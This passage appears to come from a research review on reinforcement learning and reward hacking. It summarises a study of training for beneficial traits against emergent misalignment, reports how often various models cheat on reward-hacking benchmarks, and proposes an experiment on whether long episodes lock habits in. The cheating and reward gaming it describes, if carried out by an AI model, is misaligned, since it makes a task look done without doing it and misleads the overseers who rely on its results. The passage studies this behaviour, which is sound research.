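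In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded good behavior instead. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model outperformed one trained for just as long on the usual data in 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not built for this purpose. Even when all the new conversations were about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects, including tests of reward hacking in code.

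The improvement depended on the reward. When the researchers kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations.

They then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Comparison model | Trained on beneficial traits |
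|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behavior rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model with beneficial traits still learned to give bad medical advice, almost as thoroughly as the model without them by the main health measure, but the damage spread much less to other behavior. The new training easily overwrote good conduct in the area it targeted, while good conduct elsewhere was more durable. The results on bad habits were similar, since chat training fixed the model's behavior in chat but left its behavior on programming tasks largely unchanged.

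The choice of comparison model limits what we can conclude from this. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make behavior harder to change. If so, a bad habit learned through equally long training could be just as durable. They warn against the "lock-in" of undesirable personas, using the term loosely for any deeply entrenched character. Their experiments varied the data and the reward, and the persistence results don't isolate any effect of γ or episode length.

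### Low cheating rates in new models

The newest models from some companies rarely cheat in tests, but other models still cheat often. In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan published a benchmark that gives agents 25 scenarios in which they can hack the reward. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

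Gray Swan argues that even low cheating rates matter because agents get many chances to cheat each day. With 20 independent chances a day, a model that cheats 4.1% of the time would cheat at least once on 57% of days, and one that cheats 0.8% of the time would do so on 15% of days.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of any model, at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat.

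A low rate of cheating doesn't show what caused it. The developers may have closed the loopholes before training, so that the model never learned to cheat. They may have penalized cheating as it appeared, or trained the model on other good behavior that carried over. A new model may also have started from cleaner data than its predecessor. Only some of these explanations involve a model losing a habit it once had.

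In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across successive production models. It hypothesized that updated training environments caused the decrease and offered some evidence for this, but it could not identify a single root cause of the incidents.

### The missing comparison

None of these results comes from comparing discount factors or episode lengths during training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses chains of linked tasks as a stand-in for longer horizons, but it tests models only after training. It can therefore show whether models cheat more on longer tasks, but not whether longer training episodes make cheating harder to remove.

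A direct experiment would train several copies of one model on tasks with the same loophole. Some copies would have short episodes and others long ones, lengthened by adding steps of the same kind so that individual steps don't become harder. Another set would keep the episodes the same and vary γ across turns. Each copy would train until it used the loophole in, say, 90% of attempts.

The researchers would then penalize the habit equally in every copy and count the attempts needed to bring it below 5%. The starting rates need to match because, in the verbal tic example, a habit at 99% takes about eight times as many updates to halve as one at 90%. That difference could easily hide an effect of the horizon or be mistaken for one.

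Long episodes might entrench the habit while the model is learning it, and they might also make the later penalty less targeted by spreading it over many unrelated steps. To separate these effects, each trained copy would have to go through correction twice, once with short episodes and once with long ones. Some copies should also continue training without the faulty reward or a penalty, to show how much the habit fades on its own.

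During correction, the researchers would record how often each copy still tried the honest approach, to help distinguish slow correction from lock-in. They would need several runs of each kind, because two runs from the same model under the same reward ended differently in Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing task.

In the closest existing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to retrain an agent that always hacked, but the retraining changed the agent's reward and its horizon at once.
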